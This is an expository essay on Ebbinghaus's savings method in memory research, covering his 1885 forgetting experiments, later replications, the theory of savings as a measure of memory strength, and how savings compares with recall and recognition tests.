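# Ebbinghaus's savings method and the relearning of forgotten material

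## What relearning can reveal that recall cannot

In memory research, savings is the reduction in the work a person needs to relearn something, compared with learning it the first time or learning comparable new material. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus built his memory experiments around this measure and published them in 1885. It is useful mainly because people may show savings for material they cannot recall at all.

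In *Memory*, Ebbinghaus introduced the idea with an imagined case. Someone learns a poem by heart and never goes over it again. Half a year later, they can recall at most a few isolated fragments, however hard they try. Relearning the poem then takes noticeably less time, or noticeably fewer repetitions, than learning it did originally, and also less than a similar poem of the same length would take now. Ebbinghaus concluded that the poem, though seemingly forgotten completely, still existed in some sense and could still have effects.

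He compared relearning the old poem with first learning it, and with learning a new poem. Someone who relearns a poem faster than they first learned it may have become better at memorising in the meantime, in which case they would learn any poem faster. Comparing the old poem with a new one, learned by the same person at the same time of life, controls for that improvement. Any remaining advantage is specific to the old poem, provided the new one is equally hard.

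Ebbinghaus used relearning because he wanted to measure memory in numbers. He could count the repetitions that went into learning, and he could measure the retention interval, the time between the end of first learning and the later test or relearning. Recall was harder to quantify, because a person either can reproduce a poem or cannot. Two poems that someone cannot recite look alike, even if one is on the verge of coming back and the other is far from it. Ebbinghaus assumed that such differences of degree exist below consciousness, but for anyone who attends only to what comes to mind, they are "equally non-existent".

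Relearning measures how much a person has retained, not just whether they can recall it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that two people each learned a poem in twenty readings and now cannot recite a line of it. One relearns it in eight readings and the other in eighteen. Both would score zero on a recitation test, but the first saved twelve readings and the second saved two. Roediger (1985), reviewing Ebbinghaus's book a century later, thought this measure was perhaps the most ingenious part of his methods. It also gave Ebbinghaus expectations he could check, namely that the saving should shrink as the interval before relearning grows and should be larger after long and careful learning than after a cursory attempt.

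Ebbinghaus thought nobody could settle in advance whether savings correctly measures what remains in memory but cannot be recalled. He compared the problem to that of a chemist, who cannot know beforehand whether the heat or the electrical effects of a reaction give the right measure of affinity, the force with which substances combine. The chemist has to adopt a measure and see whether it yields consistent results and correct predictions. Ebbinghaus applied this caution only to the measure and did not doubt that something had persisted, though that claim is the more contestable part of his argument.

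### Three kinds of evidence for a persisting memory

In the opening pages of the book, Ebbinghaus wrote that mental states continue to exist after they leave consciousness. Nobody can observe them directly, but he held that we can infer them from their effects, with about the same certainty as we infer the existence of stars below the horizon. He sorted these effects into three groups.

In voluntary recall, a person tries to bring back a name or a scene. Unwanted images come up too, but the right one is usually among them, and the person recognises it. Ebbinghaus thought it absurd to suppose that the will had created the image out of nothing.

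A past mental state can also come back without any attempt to retrieve it, sometimes after years. Other thoughts present at the time trigger these returns in the regular ways that psychologists of Ebbinghaus's day called the laws of association. Usually the person recognises what has come back. When they don't, they can only infer that the present image must match an earlier one.

In the remaining group, earlier experiences have effects without returning to consciousness. Having thought in a certain way before makes it easier to think in a similar way again. Someone who has worked through many problems of one type, for example, solves the next more quickly without recalling any of the earlier ones.

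Only this last group, the effects that never reach consciousness, calls for something like a relearning test. If a person can recall something at will, an experimenter can simply ask for it. Involuntary memories can't be summoned on request, but the person can report them when they occur. An unconscious effect leaves the person nothing to report. According to Roediger (1990), modern recall and recognition tests can accurately measure voluntary recollection, can sometimes detect involuntary recollection, and inevitably miss unconscious knowledge. To detect such knowledge, the experimenter has to set a task that the old experience might make easier, and then measure how easily the person does it.

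Psychologists now call the two sides of this divide explicit and implicit memory. In *Implicit Memory*, Schacter (1987) described explicit memory as conscious recollection of a recent event and implicit memory as better performance on a test without conscious recollection. Relearning can test implicit memory, but not in isolation, because someone who can still recite half a poem will also relearn it quickly. Faster relearning points to an unconscious effect only if the person has first tried and failed to recall the material.

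Ebbinghaus also defined these silent effects loosely. He included the whole "boundless domain of the effect of accumulated experiences", which covers general skill as well as what remains of any particular thing learned. A person who has memorised a hundred poems may learn the next one faster because of that practice, but this is not evidence that any trace of a particular earlier poem remains. The argument about the half-forgotten poem requires an effect specific to that poem.

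### The tests, tried on one word pair

Forgotten material is supposed to leave a trace, meaning any lasting change that learning makes in the learner, whether or not behaviour shows it. In the early twentieth century, the German biologist Richard Semon gave this idea its best-known technical name, "engram". According to *The memory engram*, a history of the search for memory's physical basis, he used the word for the permanent change that a passing stimulus leaves in nervous tissue. The definition of a trace usefully leaves open where the change is and what form it takes. Ebbinghaus listed the metaphors of his time (stored-up ideas, engraved images, well-beaten paths) and remarked that the only certain thing about them was that they did not fit.

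Psychologists often study memory traces with paired associates, a cue and a target learned together, such as the number 17 and the word QUEEN. A person studies a list of such pairs until reaching a criterion, the level of performance at which learning stops. The criterion might be recalling the right word for every number in one run through the list. For a poem, Ebbinghaus used the first smooth recitation without error.

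If the learner sometimes continues past the mark for having learned the material and sometimes stops before it, some of the difference between first learning and relearning will come from the stopping point rather than from memory. Ebbinghaus also required that the same material, under the same conditions, take the same number of repetitions to reach the mark. He knew that no single attempt would meet this requirement exactly, so he looked for stable averages over many attempts. Without them, a saving of three or four repetitions could simply mean that the learner was performing unusually well that morning.

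Some weeks after learning the list, the person comes back, and the experimenter can test the pair in several ways.

In cued recall, the person sees the number 17 and must produce the word QUEEN. The number is the only cue, and a blank or a wrong word counts as a failure.

In a recognition test, the person must pick out or match what they learned from the options shown. They might see 17 beside QUEEN, RIVER and CANDLE and have to choose one. This is usually considered the more generous test because the answer is in front of them. Roediger, Weinstein and Agarwal (2010), in *Forgetting*, described recognition tests as supplying strong "copy cues", meaning copies of the learned items. Scores also reflect guessing, since with three options a person who remembers nothing will be right about a third of the time.

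In relearning, the experimenter presents the pair 17 and QUEEN together again, and the person studies the list until they reach the original criterion. Suppose the pair took six presentations to learn originally and takes two now. The saving is four presentations, or two thirds of the original six.

In a relearning test, unlike the other tests, the experimenter gives the person the answer. Their eventual ability to say QUEEN on seeing 17 is therefore not evidence of memory, since a newcomer to the list could learn to do the same. The evidence is how quickly they relearn the pair compared with a standard, either their first learning or a new pair of the same difficulty. A wrong standard can produce apparent savings when no memory survives, or hide the savings from a memory that does.

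The same feature lets relearning reveal memory that the other tests can miss. A person might fail to produce QUEEN, fail to choose it from the three words, and still need fewer presentations to relearn the pair than to learn a new one. The proposed explanation is a subthreshold trace, one too weak to produce a correct answer on a given test but able to affect later learning.

### Three things that "forgotten" can mean

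Calling the pair forgotten in such a case is natural but ambiguous. Della Sala and Cubelli (2021), in *Forgetting*, defined forgetting as a lack of availability that may be "partial or total, temporary or permanent", which covers both a name that comes back after lunch and one that never does. Laboratory definitions also vary. Among the studies in *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, a 2026 systematic review, some defined forgetting as a drop in recall, some as a loss of access, and some by contrasts in brain activity.

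Memory researchers agree that a person can forget only what they once learned. Roediger and colleagues gave the example of the fifteenth name in the Auckland telephone book, which hardly anyone has forgotten because hardly anyone ever knew it. Reaching a criterion at first learning is also useful here because it shows that the person once knew the material.

Saying that something has been forgotten can mean at least three different things, which correspond closely to distinctions drawn by the philosopher Matthew Frise. In *Forgetting*, Frise (2018) distinguished between failing to access information on one occasion, the information being inaccessible, and the information having been eliminated. He pointed out that being stopped on the road to a destination does not make the destination inaccessible, because every route would have to be blocked.

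*The person fails this test.* Shown 17, they say nothing, or say RIVER. Anyone can observe this without taking a view on what is in the person's head. Some psychologists require slightly more before they call it forgetting. In *Forgetting*, Davis, Loftus and colleagues (2007) set out their competing views of the term in four short chapters. John Wixted's view was the strictest, because he required that the same cue had once worked. In his notation, forgetting has occurred when p(R₁|q) > p(R₂|q), where q is the cue, R₁ is retrieving the item at an earlier time and R₂ is retrieving it later. In his example, someone eats at a restaurant called Maria's Cocina. If "Maria" brings "Cocina" to mind the next day but not a month later, the diner has forgotten. If a weaker cue fails, that shows only that the cue was weaker. His definition also excludes people who were distracted while studying and never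 properly learned the item.

The claim that the person would fail every test means that no hint, context or set of options, including those nobody has tried, would lead the person to produce QUEEN or pick it out. A run of failures makes this more plausible but doesn't establish it, because the next cue might work. "Test" here means an attempt to retrieve the item, so relearning does not count as one. A memory that no cue can retrieve could still reduce the work of relearning the item.

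In Davis and colleagues, Michael Davis called the complete loss of a memory trace the "strong form of forgetting." To demonstrate it, he argued, one would have to identify every cellular and molecular change that occurred when the memory formed, then show that each had returned to its original state. He required this of every change because any residue might support some retrieval or saving, given a clever enough experiment. Since nobody could make such measurements on any organism, he judged the concept scientifically unhelpful.

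Roediger and colleagues agreed with him, and added that a latent trace might remain even if a person failed every test known to psychologists. This does not mean that all traces last for ever. They asked readers to think of everything that happened to them at the age of seven, most of which they could have described the next day. They strongly doubted that all of it was still dormant in the brain, but admitted that this was a matter of faith. Complete loss may well be common, even though it is close to impossible to prove in any given case.

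The three claims differ in strength. If nothing remains, the person will fail every test, apart from lucky guesses, and if they would fail every test, they will fail this one. The reverse inferences don't hold, so a finding about relearning should be judged by which claim it bears on. A blank in response to 17 supports only the claim that the person fails this test. Faster relearning after that blank, if the standard of comparison was fair, counts against the claim that nothing remains, but it doesn't show whether a better cue would have brought QUEEN back. If relearning is no faster than learning a new pair, the trace may have gone, or it may have been too faint for that experiment to detect.

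Ebbinghaus's example of the poem meets only the weakest of the three criteria. His imagined learner tries to recite the poem and fails, but nobody tests whether they can pick out its verses from among new ones.

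## Ebbinghaus's experiment and the savings score

For his measurements, Ebbinghaus wanted material that he could produce in any quantity and that was all about equally hard to learn, so he made up syllables, each with a vowel or diphthong between two consonants. With 19 opening consonants, 11 vowel sounds and 11 closing consonants, he had about 2,300 syllables, which he mixed, drew at random and arranged in rows. He set used syllables aside until he had gone through the whole stock, then mixed them all and started again.

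Poems would have brought in too many other influences, because their lines vary in tone and a striking image is easier to remember than a dull one. Nonsense syllables removed most of these influences, though Ebbinghaus warned readers not to overestimate this advantage. Some rows of syllables were far harder to learn than others for reasons he could not find, and his times for passages of Byron's *Don Juan* varied no more than his times for nonsense that took about as long to learn. The more certain advantages were practical. He could make a row exactly 13 or 16 syllables long, which nobody can do to a stanza without damaging it, and he never ran out of new rows.

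### How he learned and relearned a list

Ebbinghaus tested only himself. He ran the forgetting experiment in 1879–80, after a long period of preliminary experiments, so that his skill at the task had stopped improving before he recorded any results. A list normally had eight rows of 13 syllables, and he worked through it as follows.

1. He read the first row aloud from beginning to end at 150 syllables a minute, keeping time by the ticking of a watch and lightly stressing every third or fourth syllable.
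2. From time to time he tried to recite the row from memory. If he hesitated, he read the rest of it through to the end before starting again. He never practised a hard stretch separately, and he used no memory tricks.
3. He stopped when he had recited the row twice in succession without error.
4. He paused for 15 seconds to note the result, then began the next row.
5. After the retention interval he relearned the same rows to the same criterion.

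Ebbinghaus asked for two recitations because a moment of unusual concentration sometimes let him recite a row that he could not repeat immediately afterwards. The second recitation only partly solved this, and in his later experiments he went back to one. He measured work in seconds because counting repetitions distracted him. When he later needed counts, he slid wooden buttons along a cord as he read, and the times and counts agreed closely enough for his purposes.

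Working alone caused Ebbinghaus two further problems. He learned more slowly late in the day. A list that took 1,027 seconds between ten and eleven in the morning took 1,173 between six and eight in the evening, so lists he learned in the morning and relearned that evening would have seemed more forgotten than they were. To correct for this, he reduced the relearning times by about 12 per cent for the nine-hour interval and 5 per cent for the one-hour interval, though he admitted that these corrections were inexact. He also knew what he expected to find, and he thought this might make him try harder on some lists than on others. The safe remedy was a second person who did not know the purpose, but he had no such person, so he hid the exact results from himself for as long as he could.

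### The savings score

Let L be the time a list took to learn and Lt the time it took to relearn after an interval t. The savings score is the share of the original work that the learner no longer has to do:

Q(t) = (L − Lt) / L

A score of 1 means the list needed no relearning, and a score of 0 means relearning took as long as the original learning. The score is negative if relearning takes longer.

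One of the lists that Ebbinghaus relearned after a day took him 1,072 seconds the first time and 811 the second. Both times include about 85 seconds for reciting each row twice. He subtracted this because the recitations took the same time however well he knew the rows, which left L = 987 seconds for the first learning and Lt = 726 for the relearning. The saving was 261 seconds, or 26.4 per cent of L (261 / 987 = 0.264).

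A single list is poor evidence because savings scores vary widely. The 26 lists that Ebbinghaus relearned after one day gave scores between 14.9 and 46.7 per cent, with an average of 33.7. Averaging many lists reduces this scatter, but it can't remove gains from general practice, which inflate any score that uses the first learning as its baseline.

### Savings from twenty minutes to a month

Ebbinghaus learned and relearned 163 lists in all. The last column of the table gives the values from a formula that he fitted afterwards.

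| Time since learning | Lists | Average saving (%) | Formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 minutes | 12 | 58.2 | 57.0 |
| About 1 hour | 16 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| About 9 hours | 12 | 35.8 | 34.5 |
| 1 day | 26 | 33.7 | 30.4 |
| 2 days | 26 | 27.8 | 28.1 |
| 6 days | 26 | 25.4 | 24.9 |
| 31 days | 45 | 21.1 | 21.2 |

Within an hour, Ebbinghaus needed more than half of the original work to relearn the material. Yet between the sixth day and the thirty-first, his savings score fell by only 4.3 points. From this slow decline, he predicted that the effect of the first learning would take an indefinitely long time to vanish completely.

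The formula is

Q = 100k / ((log t)^c + k), with k = 1.84 and c = 1.25

Here Q is a percentage, the logarithm is to base 10, and t is the time in minutes, counted from one minute before the end of learning, so t is 1 when learning stops. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the formula then gives a saving of 100 per cent, as it should. After a day, t is 1,440, its logarithm is 3.16, and raising this to the power 1.25 gives 4.21. The saving is then 184 / (4.21 + 1.84), or 30.4 per cent.

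The formula depends on time only through its logarithm, so the curve flattens greatly. At ten years, it would still give a saving of about 14.5 per cent. No measurement beyond 31 days supports that figure, and Ebbinghaus would not have defended it, since he had estimated the constants roughly and valued the formula only as a "shorthand statement" of results found once, with one person.

Ebbinghaus suspected that one of the seven values, the score after one day, was a point or two too high. The score fell by 2.1 points between nine hours and one day, then by 5.9 points over the next day, although everywhere else forgetting slowed down as time passed. He did not find this believable, even if sleep slows forgetting. But in 1883–84 he relearned seven more lists after a day, with rows of 12 syllables, and they gave a similar score of 33.4 per cent, so he left the matter open.

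### A replication by one Dutch student

Some early replications presented one syllable every two seconds, compared with every 0.4 seconds in Ebbinghaus's study. The slower pace leaves time to find meanings in the nonsense. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, kept to the original pace. Joeri Dros, then 22, was the only subject. He practised on 33 lists, then spent about 70 hours over 75 days learning and relearning 69 more. Each list had eight rows of 13 syllables built to sound Dutch. He relearned ten lists at every interval except the nine-hour one, when he relearned nine. He stopped at one correct recitation.

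Murre and Dros compared Dros's scores with Ebbinghaus's and with those of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of a 1991 German replication. All figures are percentages.

| Time since learning | Original | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2 | 54.4 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| 1 hour | 44.2 | 43.2 | 32.5 | 37.3 |
| 9 hours | 35.8 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| 1 day | 33.7 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 31.7 |
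| 2 days | 27.8 | 36.5 | 28.6 | 23.0 |
| 6 days | 25.4 | 30.9 | 20.5 | 16.8 |
| 31 days | 21.1 | 25.8 | 20.1 | 4.1 |

The four people's results agree well, given that they were collected more than a century apart. Savings fell quickly in the first hours for all four, and all but Dros still saved at least a fifth of the work after a month. The paper presents Dros's scores as based on time, but the scores compared here match his counts of repetitions. By time, he saved about 42 per cent after 20 minutes and 9 per cent after 31 days, and the 31-day score is still far below the others.

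Part of that gap probably arises because the score compares relearning time with the original learning time. Dros needed an average of 2.67 seconds more per list with each day of the experiment, perhaps because of fatigue or interference from earlier lists. Because time was short, he had learned all the 31-day lists near the beginning, when he was fastest, and relearned them when he was slower. Two of the ten took longer to relearn than to learn. When Murre and Dros corrected for the drift, the 31-day score rose to 13.7 per cent. If Dros had also learned some new lists on the days when he relearned the old ones, he could have measured directly how much slower he had become.

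The puzzle about the first day came up again in the replication. Savings at one or two days looked too high for a smooth curve in all four people, so Murre and Dros fitted a curve that allowed a constant upward jump for every interval of a day or more. The estimated jump was 13.1 points for Mack, 6.3 for Seitz, 3.0 for Ebbinghaus and 1.1 for Dros. Adding the jump improved the Akaike information criterion, which weighs closeness of fit against the number of constants, by 1.6 on average, and they treat a difference of 2 as meaningful. In their abstract, they call the jump most probable, which is stronger than these numbers warrant, since much of the evidence comes from Mack. Such a jump is expected from research on sleep and memory, but nobody in these experiments skipped a night's sleep for comparison.

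Seven data points also do not settle which equation describes forgetting. Ebbinghaus's logarithmic formula fits his own data almost perfectly and Dros's less well. A sum of two exponential curves fits Dros's and Mack's data better, but Ebbinghaus's worse. Averaged over the four people, no main candidate beat another by the margin of 2.

Murre and Dros illustrated a limit of the method with an extreme case, a person who learns any row in one reading and always forgets it within ten minutes. A day later, this person would again need only one reading. Murre and Dros describe this as perfect savings, but the formula gives (1 − 1) / 1, or zero. Neither figure would measure how much the person had retained, because relearning that begins with a reading always takes at least one. The method therefore requires material that takes many readings to learn.

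### What the score measures if memory has a single strength

Seconds saved are a fact about work, and it takes a theory to turn them into a fact about memory. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, supplied a simple one. They supposed that the memory of a list has a strength that a single number can express, and that each second of study adds the same amount, ν. After L seconds the strength is νL, just enough to meet the criterion. Time then reduces it to a fraction f(t), so νL·f(t) remains. Relearning adds strength at the same rate as before, νLt in all, and ends at the same criterion. Therefore

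νL·f(t) + νLt = νL

Dividing by ν gives L·f(t) + Lt = L, and rearranging gives

f(t) = (L − Lt) / L = Q(t)

The savings score then equals the fraction of strength that has survived. It doesn't depend on the learning rate or on the strength that the criterion demands. Suppose a quick learner needs 20 minutes to learn a list and a slow one needs 40, and each has lost half of the strength a week later. The quick learner needs 10 minutes to relearn the list and the slow one needs 20, so both score 50 per cent. On this theory, the forgetting curve should look the same whether learners stop at 30, 80 or 100 per cent correct. Murre and Chessa call savings a pure measure in this sense.

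If the probability of recall is the initial strength multiplied by f(t), raw recall scores fall by more percentage points for strong memories than for weak ones over the same interval. Someone who starts at 80 per cent and loses half drops 40 points, while someone who starts at 40 per cent and loses half drops 20. Dividing each later score by the initial one would remove this difference. The savings score is already a ratio, so on these assumptions that is why it doesn't depend on initial strength.

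Ebbinghaus had already found that savings varied with the material. Rows of 12 syllables took him 16.5 repetitions to learn and gave a saving of 33.3 per cent a day later. Rows of 24 took 44 repetitions and gave 48.9 per cent, and rows of 36 took 55 and gave 58.2. A stanza of *Don Juan* took fewer than eight repetitions and still gave a saving of about half. The derivation fits these results only if f(t) differs from one kind of material to another. It shows that the score need not depend on the initial strength, but two kinds of list may still differ in score because they fade differently.

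### Predicting the effect of more or less study

The theory also makes a prediction about study that stops early. Suppose that someone studies for only L1 seconds, less than the L seconds needed to reach the criterion. The strength is then νL1, and after an interval t it has fallen to νL1·Q(t). The person now studies for L2 seconds until they do reach the criterion:

νL1·Q(t) + νL2 = νL

L2 = L − Q(t)·L1

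Plotted against the first day's study time, the second day's should fall along a straight line.

Ebbinghaus wanted to know whether each extra repetition strengthens a memory by the same amount or by less and less. He read rows of 16 syllables a fixed number of times, between 8 and 64. A day later, he studied them until he could recite them once without error. Learning six rows he had not read before took him 1,270 seconds on average. Each reading of all six rows on the first day saved about 12.7 seconds of learning on the second, roughly a third of the time the reading had taken.

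Murre and Chessa took L = 1,270 from this experiment and Q = 0.337 from the earlier one-day result. At 6.7 seconds per row, one reading of all six rows takes 40.2 seconds. Eight readings make L1 about 322 seconds, so the prediction is 1,270 − 0.337 × 322, or about 1,162. The table gives the other predictions, calculated the same way.

| Readings on day 1 | Predicted time on day 2 (s) | Observed time (s) |
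|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,270 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 1,162 | 1,167 |
| 16 | 1,053 | 1,078 |
| 24 | 945 | 975 |
| 32 | 836 | 863 |
| 42 | 701 | 697 |
| 53 | 552 | 585 |
| 64 | 403 | 454 |

This is impressive for a line drawn without fitting any constant to these times. Murre and Chessa report that it explains 99.75 per cent of the variance. They get the same percentage with 6.38 seconds a row, although the predicted times are then much closer to the observed ones, so the percentage must measure how straight the observed points lie, not how close the predictions are to them. The original predictions are slightly too short in six of the seven cases, by 51 seconds after 64 readings. The better value of 6.38 is also below the 6.6 to 6.8 seconds a row that Ebbinghaus reported.

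The score of 0.337 came from rows of 13 syllables, not 16, though Murre and Chessa treat the material as the same. The difference in length made little difference here, although it could have affected the score because savings varied with length. With 16-syllable rows, 32 readings, about the number needed for one recitation, saved 407 of the 1,270 seconds, or 32 per cent.

A more serious mismatch is that the line extends beyond the range of the formula, which applies to study that stops short of the criterion. Ebbinghaus reached the criterion with these rows after about 32 readings. Including the cases with 42, 53 and 64 readings therefore also requires assuming that strength keeps growing at the same rate after the learner can already recite the row.

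Ebbinghaus found that each added repetition saves less relearning if study continues for long enough. He needed a total of 107 repetitions on average to learn six rows of 12 syllables, then continued to a total of about 410. At his usual rate for such rows, each repetition saved three tenths of a repetition the next day, so 410 should have saved 123. That is more than the 107 he first needed, so he should have been able to recite the rows the next day without further study. Instead he needed another 41 repetitions. The last few hundred had added very little, and he suspected that the decline had already begun by 64 readings but was hidden by the scatter in his results. Fatigue may have contributed, since he reported exhaustion and headaches even at 64.

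In this experiment, Ebbinghaus saved time even on rows he no longer recognised. A day after only 8 or 16 readings, he knew the rows were the old ones only because he had set up the experiment. After 53 or 64 readings, he recognised them as "old acquaintances". Each reading saved about 12 or 13 seconds in both cases. This is better evidence than the poem, because he compared the unrecognised rows with the time that new rows took. It still rests on one man's impression of familiarity, as he did not test himself by mixing old rows with new ones.

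### Where the theory of a single strength breaks down

An experiment in the same book directly tests the idea that a single number, its strength, describes the state of a memory. Ebbinghaus relearned some rows of syllables every day for six days, each time to one perfect recitation. If strength were all that mattered, a row would be in the same state at the end of every session, because each session ended at the same criterion. It would then lose the same amount overnight and need the same number of repetitions the next day. A row of 12 syllables took 16.5 repetitions on the first day and 11 on the second, so it should have taken about 11 on every later day. It took 7.5 on the third day, then 5, 3 and 2.5.

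After each relearning, Ebbinghaus forgot less of the rows overnight, even though he always stopped at the same point. The rows had therefore changed in a way that a recitation could not detect. Murre and Chessa derived their result for one learning and one relearning, and these figures do not contradict it in that case. But predicting what happens to a memory next requires knowing its history as well as its strength.

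Learning a list also involves many separate memories. Dros found the first two and last three syllables of a row much easier than the middle ones, and Murre and Dros noted that the forgetting curve therefore averages over syllables he knew very well and ones he barely knew. The time he needed for a row depends heavily on its hardest syllables, since he could not stop until he knew all thirteen.

The most damaging objection was to the assumption that study always adds strength in equal steps. According to Murre and Chessa, Nelson (1985) argued that savings scores form an interval scale only if learning is linear. On an interval scale, equal differences in the score represent equal differences in what is measured, so a drop from 60 to 50 per cent would mean the same loss of memory as a drop from 30 to 20. Wixted (1990) argued that if learning is nonlinear and nobody knows its form, fitting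 a forgetting curve to savings is meaningless.

Murre and Chessa reply that linear growth is a reasonable assumption for Ebbinghaus's data. In his table, the relation between study on the first day and relearning on the second is close to a straight line, as their theory predicts.

The straight line supports them less than it seems to, because other kinds of growth predict the same line. Suppose strength grows with the square root of study time, so each minute adds less than the one before. Someone who studies for L1 seconds and keeps a fraction f of the resulting strength has f√L1 left. A newcomer would reach that strength after f²·L1 seconds, so relearning takes L − f²·L1 seconds. The savings score after full learning is also f² under this rule, and substituting it gives the same equation, L2 = L − Q(t)·L1. The table therefore fits both steady growth and square-root growth. A score of 0.337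 means that about a third of the strength survived the day if growth is steady, but 58 per cent if it follows the square root.

The fit counts against some alternatives. If strength had been levelling off towards a ceiling by 64 readings, the later readings would have saved noticeably less than the early ones, and they did not. But a straight line is not enough to show that Q(t) equals f(t).

The meaning of the forgetting curve depends on which growth rule applies. Suppose a memory weakens at an even pace, from full strength to 75, 50 and then 25 per cent. With square-root growth, the savings scores would be 100, 56, 25 and 6 per cent, which drop steeply at first and then flatten out. Some of the shape of Ebbinghaus's curve could therefore come from how study builds strength rather than how time erodes it. Under either rule, a higher score still means that more strength remains. A score of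 zero still means that none remains, provided that the learner gains strength no faster the second time.

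## Savings, recall and recognition compared

Experimenters can report recall, recognition and relearning as percentages, but the percentages measure different things. The psychologist Robert Crowder made this point in a 1976 textbook by asking how a 50 per cent saving in relearning trials compares with six items recalled from a list of ten (quoted in Groninger and Groninger, 1980, *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*).

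To illustrate the difficulty, suppose someone learns ten words by alternating study trials with recall tests, and first recalls all ten after the tenth trial. A week later they take a recall test, then relearn the list in the same way.

| Study trials so far | Words recalled, first learning | Words recalled, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 |
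| 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | – |
| 7 | 8 | – |
| 8 | 9 | – |
| 9 | 9 | – |
| 10 | 10 | – |

This person's results match both of Crowder's numbers. They recall six of the ten words before any new study, and they relearn the list in five trials instead of ten, a saving of 50 per cent. The higher recall score doesn't mean that they did better at recall than at relearning, because recall is measured in words and savings in trials, and they didn't learn the words at a steady rate. They originally learned six words in the first four trials and only four in the last six.

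The saving also depends on the criterion. If both sessions had stopped at eight words, learning would have taken six trials and relearning two, a saving of 67 per cent. With a criterion of five words, the learner would have passed before any relearning and saved 100 per cent. Murre and Chessa's theory treats the list as a single memory that grows by equal steps, so the criterion should make no difference, but this learner gains quickly at first and slowly later.

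Savings and recall scores agree only at the top of their scales, where someone who can already recall all ten words has nothing to relearn. A person who recalls nothing may still save a good deal of work in relearning. Savings can also be negative, as they were for two of Dros's lists, while a recall score cannot. Murre and Chessa attribute the difference to how the experiments are run. In a typical recall experiment, the experimenter fixes the study time and measures how much people recall, whereas in a savings experiment the experimenter fixes how much people must recall and measures how long they study. For this reason, among others, Murre and Chessa hold that savings are not directly comparable with the probability of a correct answer in cued recall.

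### Guessing in recognition tests

A recognition score includes lucky guesses, and their number depends on the form of the test. Groninger and Groninger tested the same 20 number-noun pairs in two ways. During learning, they showed each number with its own noun and four others, so blind guessing would give about four right answers in 20. Some weeks later, they gave people a sheet with all the numbers and nouns and asked them to match the two. Random matching gives one correct pair on average, so four correct answers would be some evidence of memory on this test but not on the first.

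A simple correction assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. If they know a proportion k of the answers and choose among m options, the proportion they get right is

p = k + (1 − k) / m

so that

k = (mp − 1) / (m − 1)

If people either know an answer or pick at random from all the options, a score of 60 per cent means that a person knew half the answers if there were five options, but only a fifth of them if there were two. This assumption is crude. Someone who can rule out two of five nouns without knowing the right one will guess correctly a third of the time, so the formula that corrects for guessing will overestimate how many answers they knew. To deal with guessing during learning, Groninger and Groninger asked for confidence ratings and did not count a pair as learned if the person chose the right noun but described the choice as "just guessing".

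Recognition scores depend as much on what the wrong options are as on how many there are. In the five-choice test, the wrong options were all nouns from the same list, so finding QUEEN familiar did not help unless the person also knew that it went with 17. If the four wrong options had been nouns from outside the list, familiarity alone would have been enough, and scores would probably have been higher even if people remembered no more.

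Guessing helps less in cued recall, though someone who remembered all 20 nouns but none of the links would still be right about once in 20 tries. In relearning, the equivalent of a chance score is the saving a person would show with no memory of the list. General practice can raise this saving well above zero.

### The claim that recognition is more sensitive

According to C. W. Luh's review in *The Conditions of Retention* (1922), the first studies of the forgetting curve measured forgetting only by relearning, and Strong was the first to extend the work to other methods, with a study of recognition in 1913. Luh also criticized a comparison between two relearning studies. Finkenbinder had compared his own results, from lists of 12 syllables, with those of Radossawljewitsch, who had used lists of 8, 12 and 16. Luh thought Finkenbinder should have used only Radossawljewitsch's results for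 12-syllable lists. Ebbinghaus's figures support Luh's objection, because his saving after a day rose with the length of the list.

Krueger (1929) described an experiment by Luh on overlearning, which means continuing to study after reaching the criterion. People studied lists of 12 syllables, in some cases for half as long again as they needed. After four hours, one day or two days, they wrote down the syllables they remembered, picked out the old syllables, or put the syllables back in order. When they wrote the syllables down, scores for the overlearned lists were 17.1 per cent higher than for the others after four hours, but 7.1 per cent lower after one day and 10.6 per cent lower after two days. According to Krueger, the results were about the same with all three tests.

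Checking whether a change in study moves each score in the same direction is a sounder way to compare tests than ranking their scores. Here all three scores moved in the same direction. The losses are hard to believe and may be due to chance. They also conflict with Ebbinghaus's finding that readings beyond the criterion continued to save him time the next day. However, this conflict can't be attributed to the difference between reproduction and relearning, because the people, lists and procedure also differed.

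Postman and Rau returned to the problem in *Retention as a function of the method of measurement* (1957). In 1980, Groninger and Groninger cited that study and Luh's as suggesting that recognition is a more sensitive measure than savings. A more sensitive measure can detect a weaker memory, and a higher percentage is not enough to show that it does. Suppose a group recognises 70 per cent of a list and saves 50 per cent of the work of relearning it. Even after correction for guessing, the recognition score would be a share of items, not of work. The saving could also include faster relearning of every item the group failed to recognise.

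To show that recognition is more sensitive than savings, an experimenter would need items that people recognise but relearn no faster than new ones. Showing that savings is more sensitive would require items that people fail to recognise but still relearn faster than new ones. Even a large difference between overall recognition and savings scores doesn't show whether either kind of item exists, so such scores do not support the ranking drawn from Luh and from Postman and Rau. Groninger and Groninger credit Nelson with the first method that allowed a direct comparison, in 1971. When he applied it to recognition in 1978, he found the reverse of the traditional ranking.

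Groninger and Groninger thought that whether savings or recognition is more sensitive matters for theories of memory. If savings is more sensitive, some traces are too weak for people to retrieve. If recognition is more sensitive, they argued, a trace is either strong enough for recognition to detect or does not exist. The second conclusion follows only if recognition detects every trace, but recognition could detect weaker traces than relearning does and still miss the weakest ones.

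Any ranking may also depend on how people studied. In an experiment by Jacoby (1973), which Groninger and Groninger describe, people learned four lists. They took the same kind of test on the first three, which led them to expect it again, but some got a different kind on the fourth. People did better at cued recall when they had expected it than when they had expected recognition or free recall (recall without cues). A comparison that trains people with recall tests therefore favors any later measure that also uses recall.

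### Why researchers gave up savings

Savings remained popular for several decades after Ebbinghaus, but Murre and Chessa find only sporadic use of it today, even though theorists still test their equations on his data. One obvious drawback is the time it takes, since every score requires two full learning sessions. Dros spent about 70 hours to obtain 69 scores, while a recall test on the same lists would have taken minutes.

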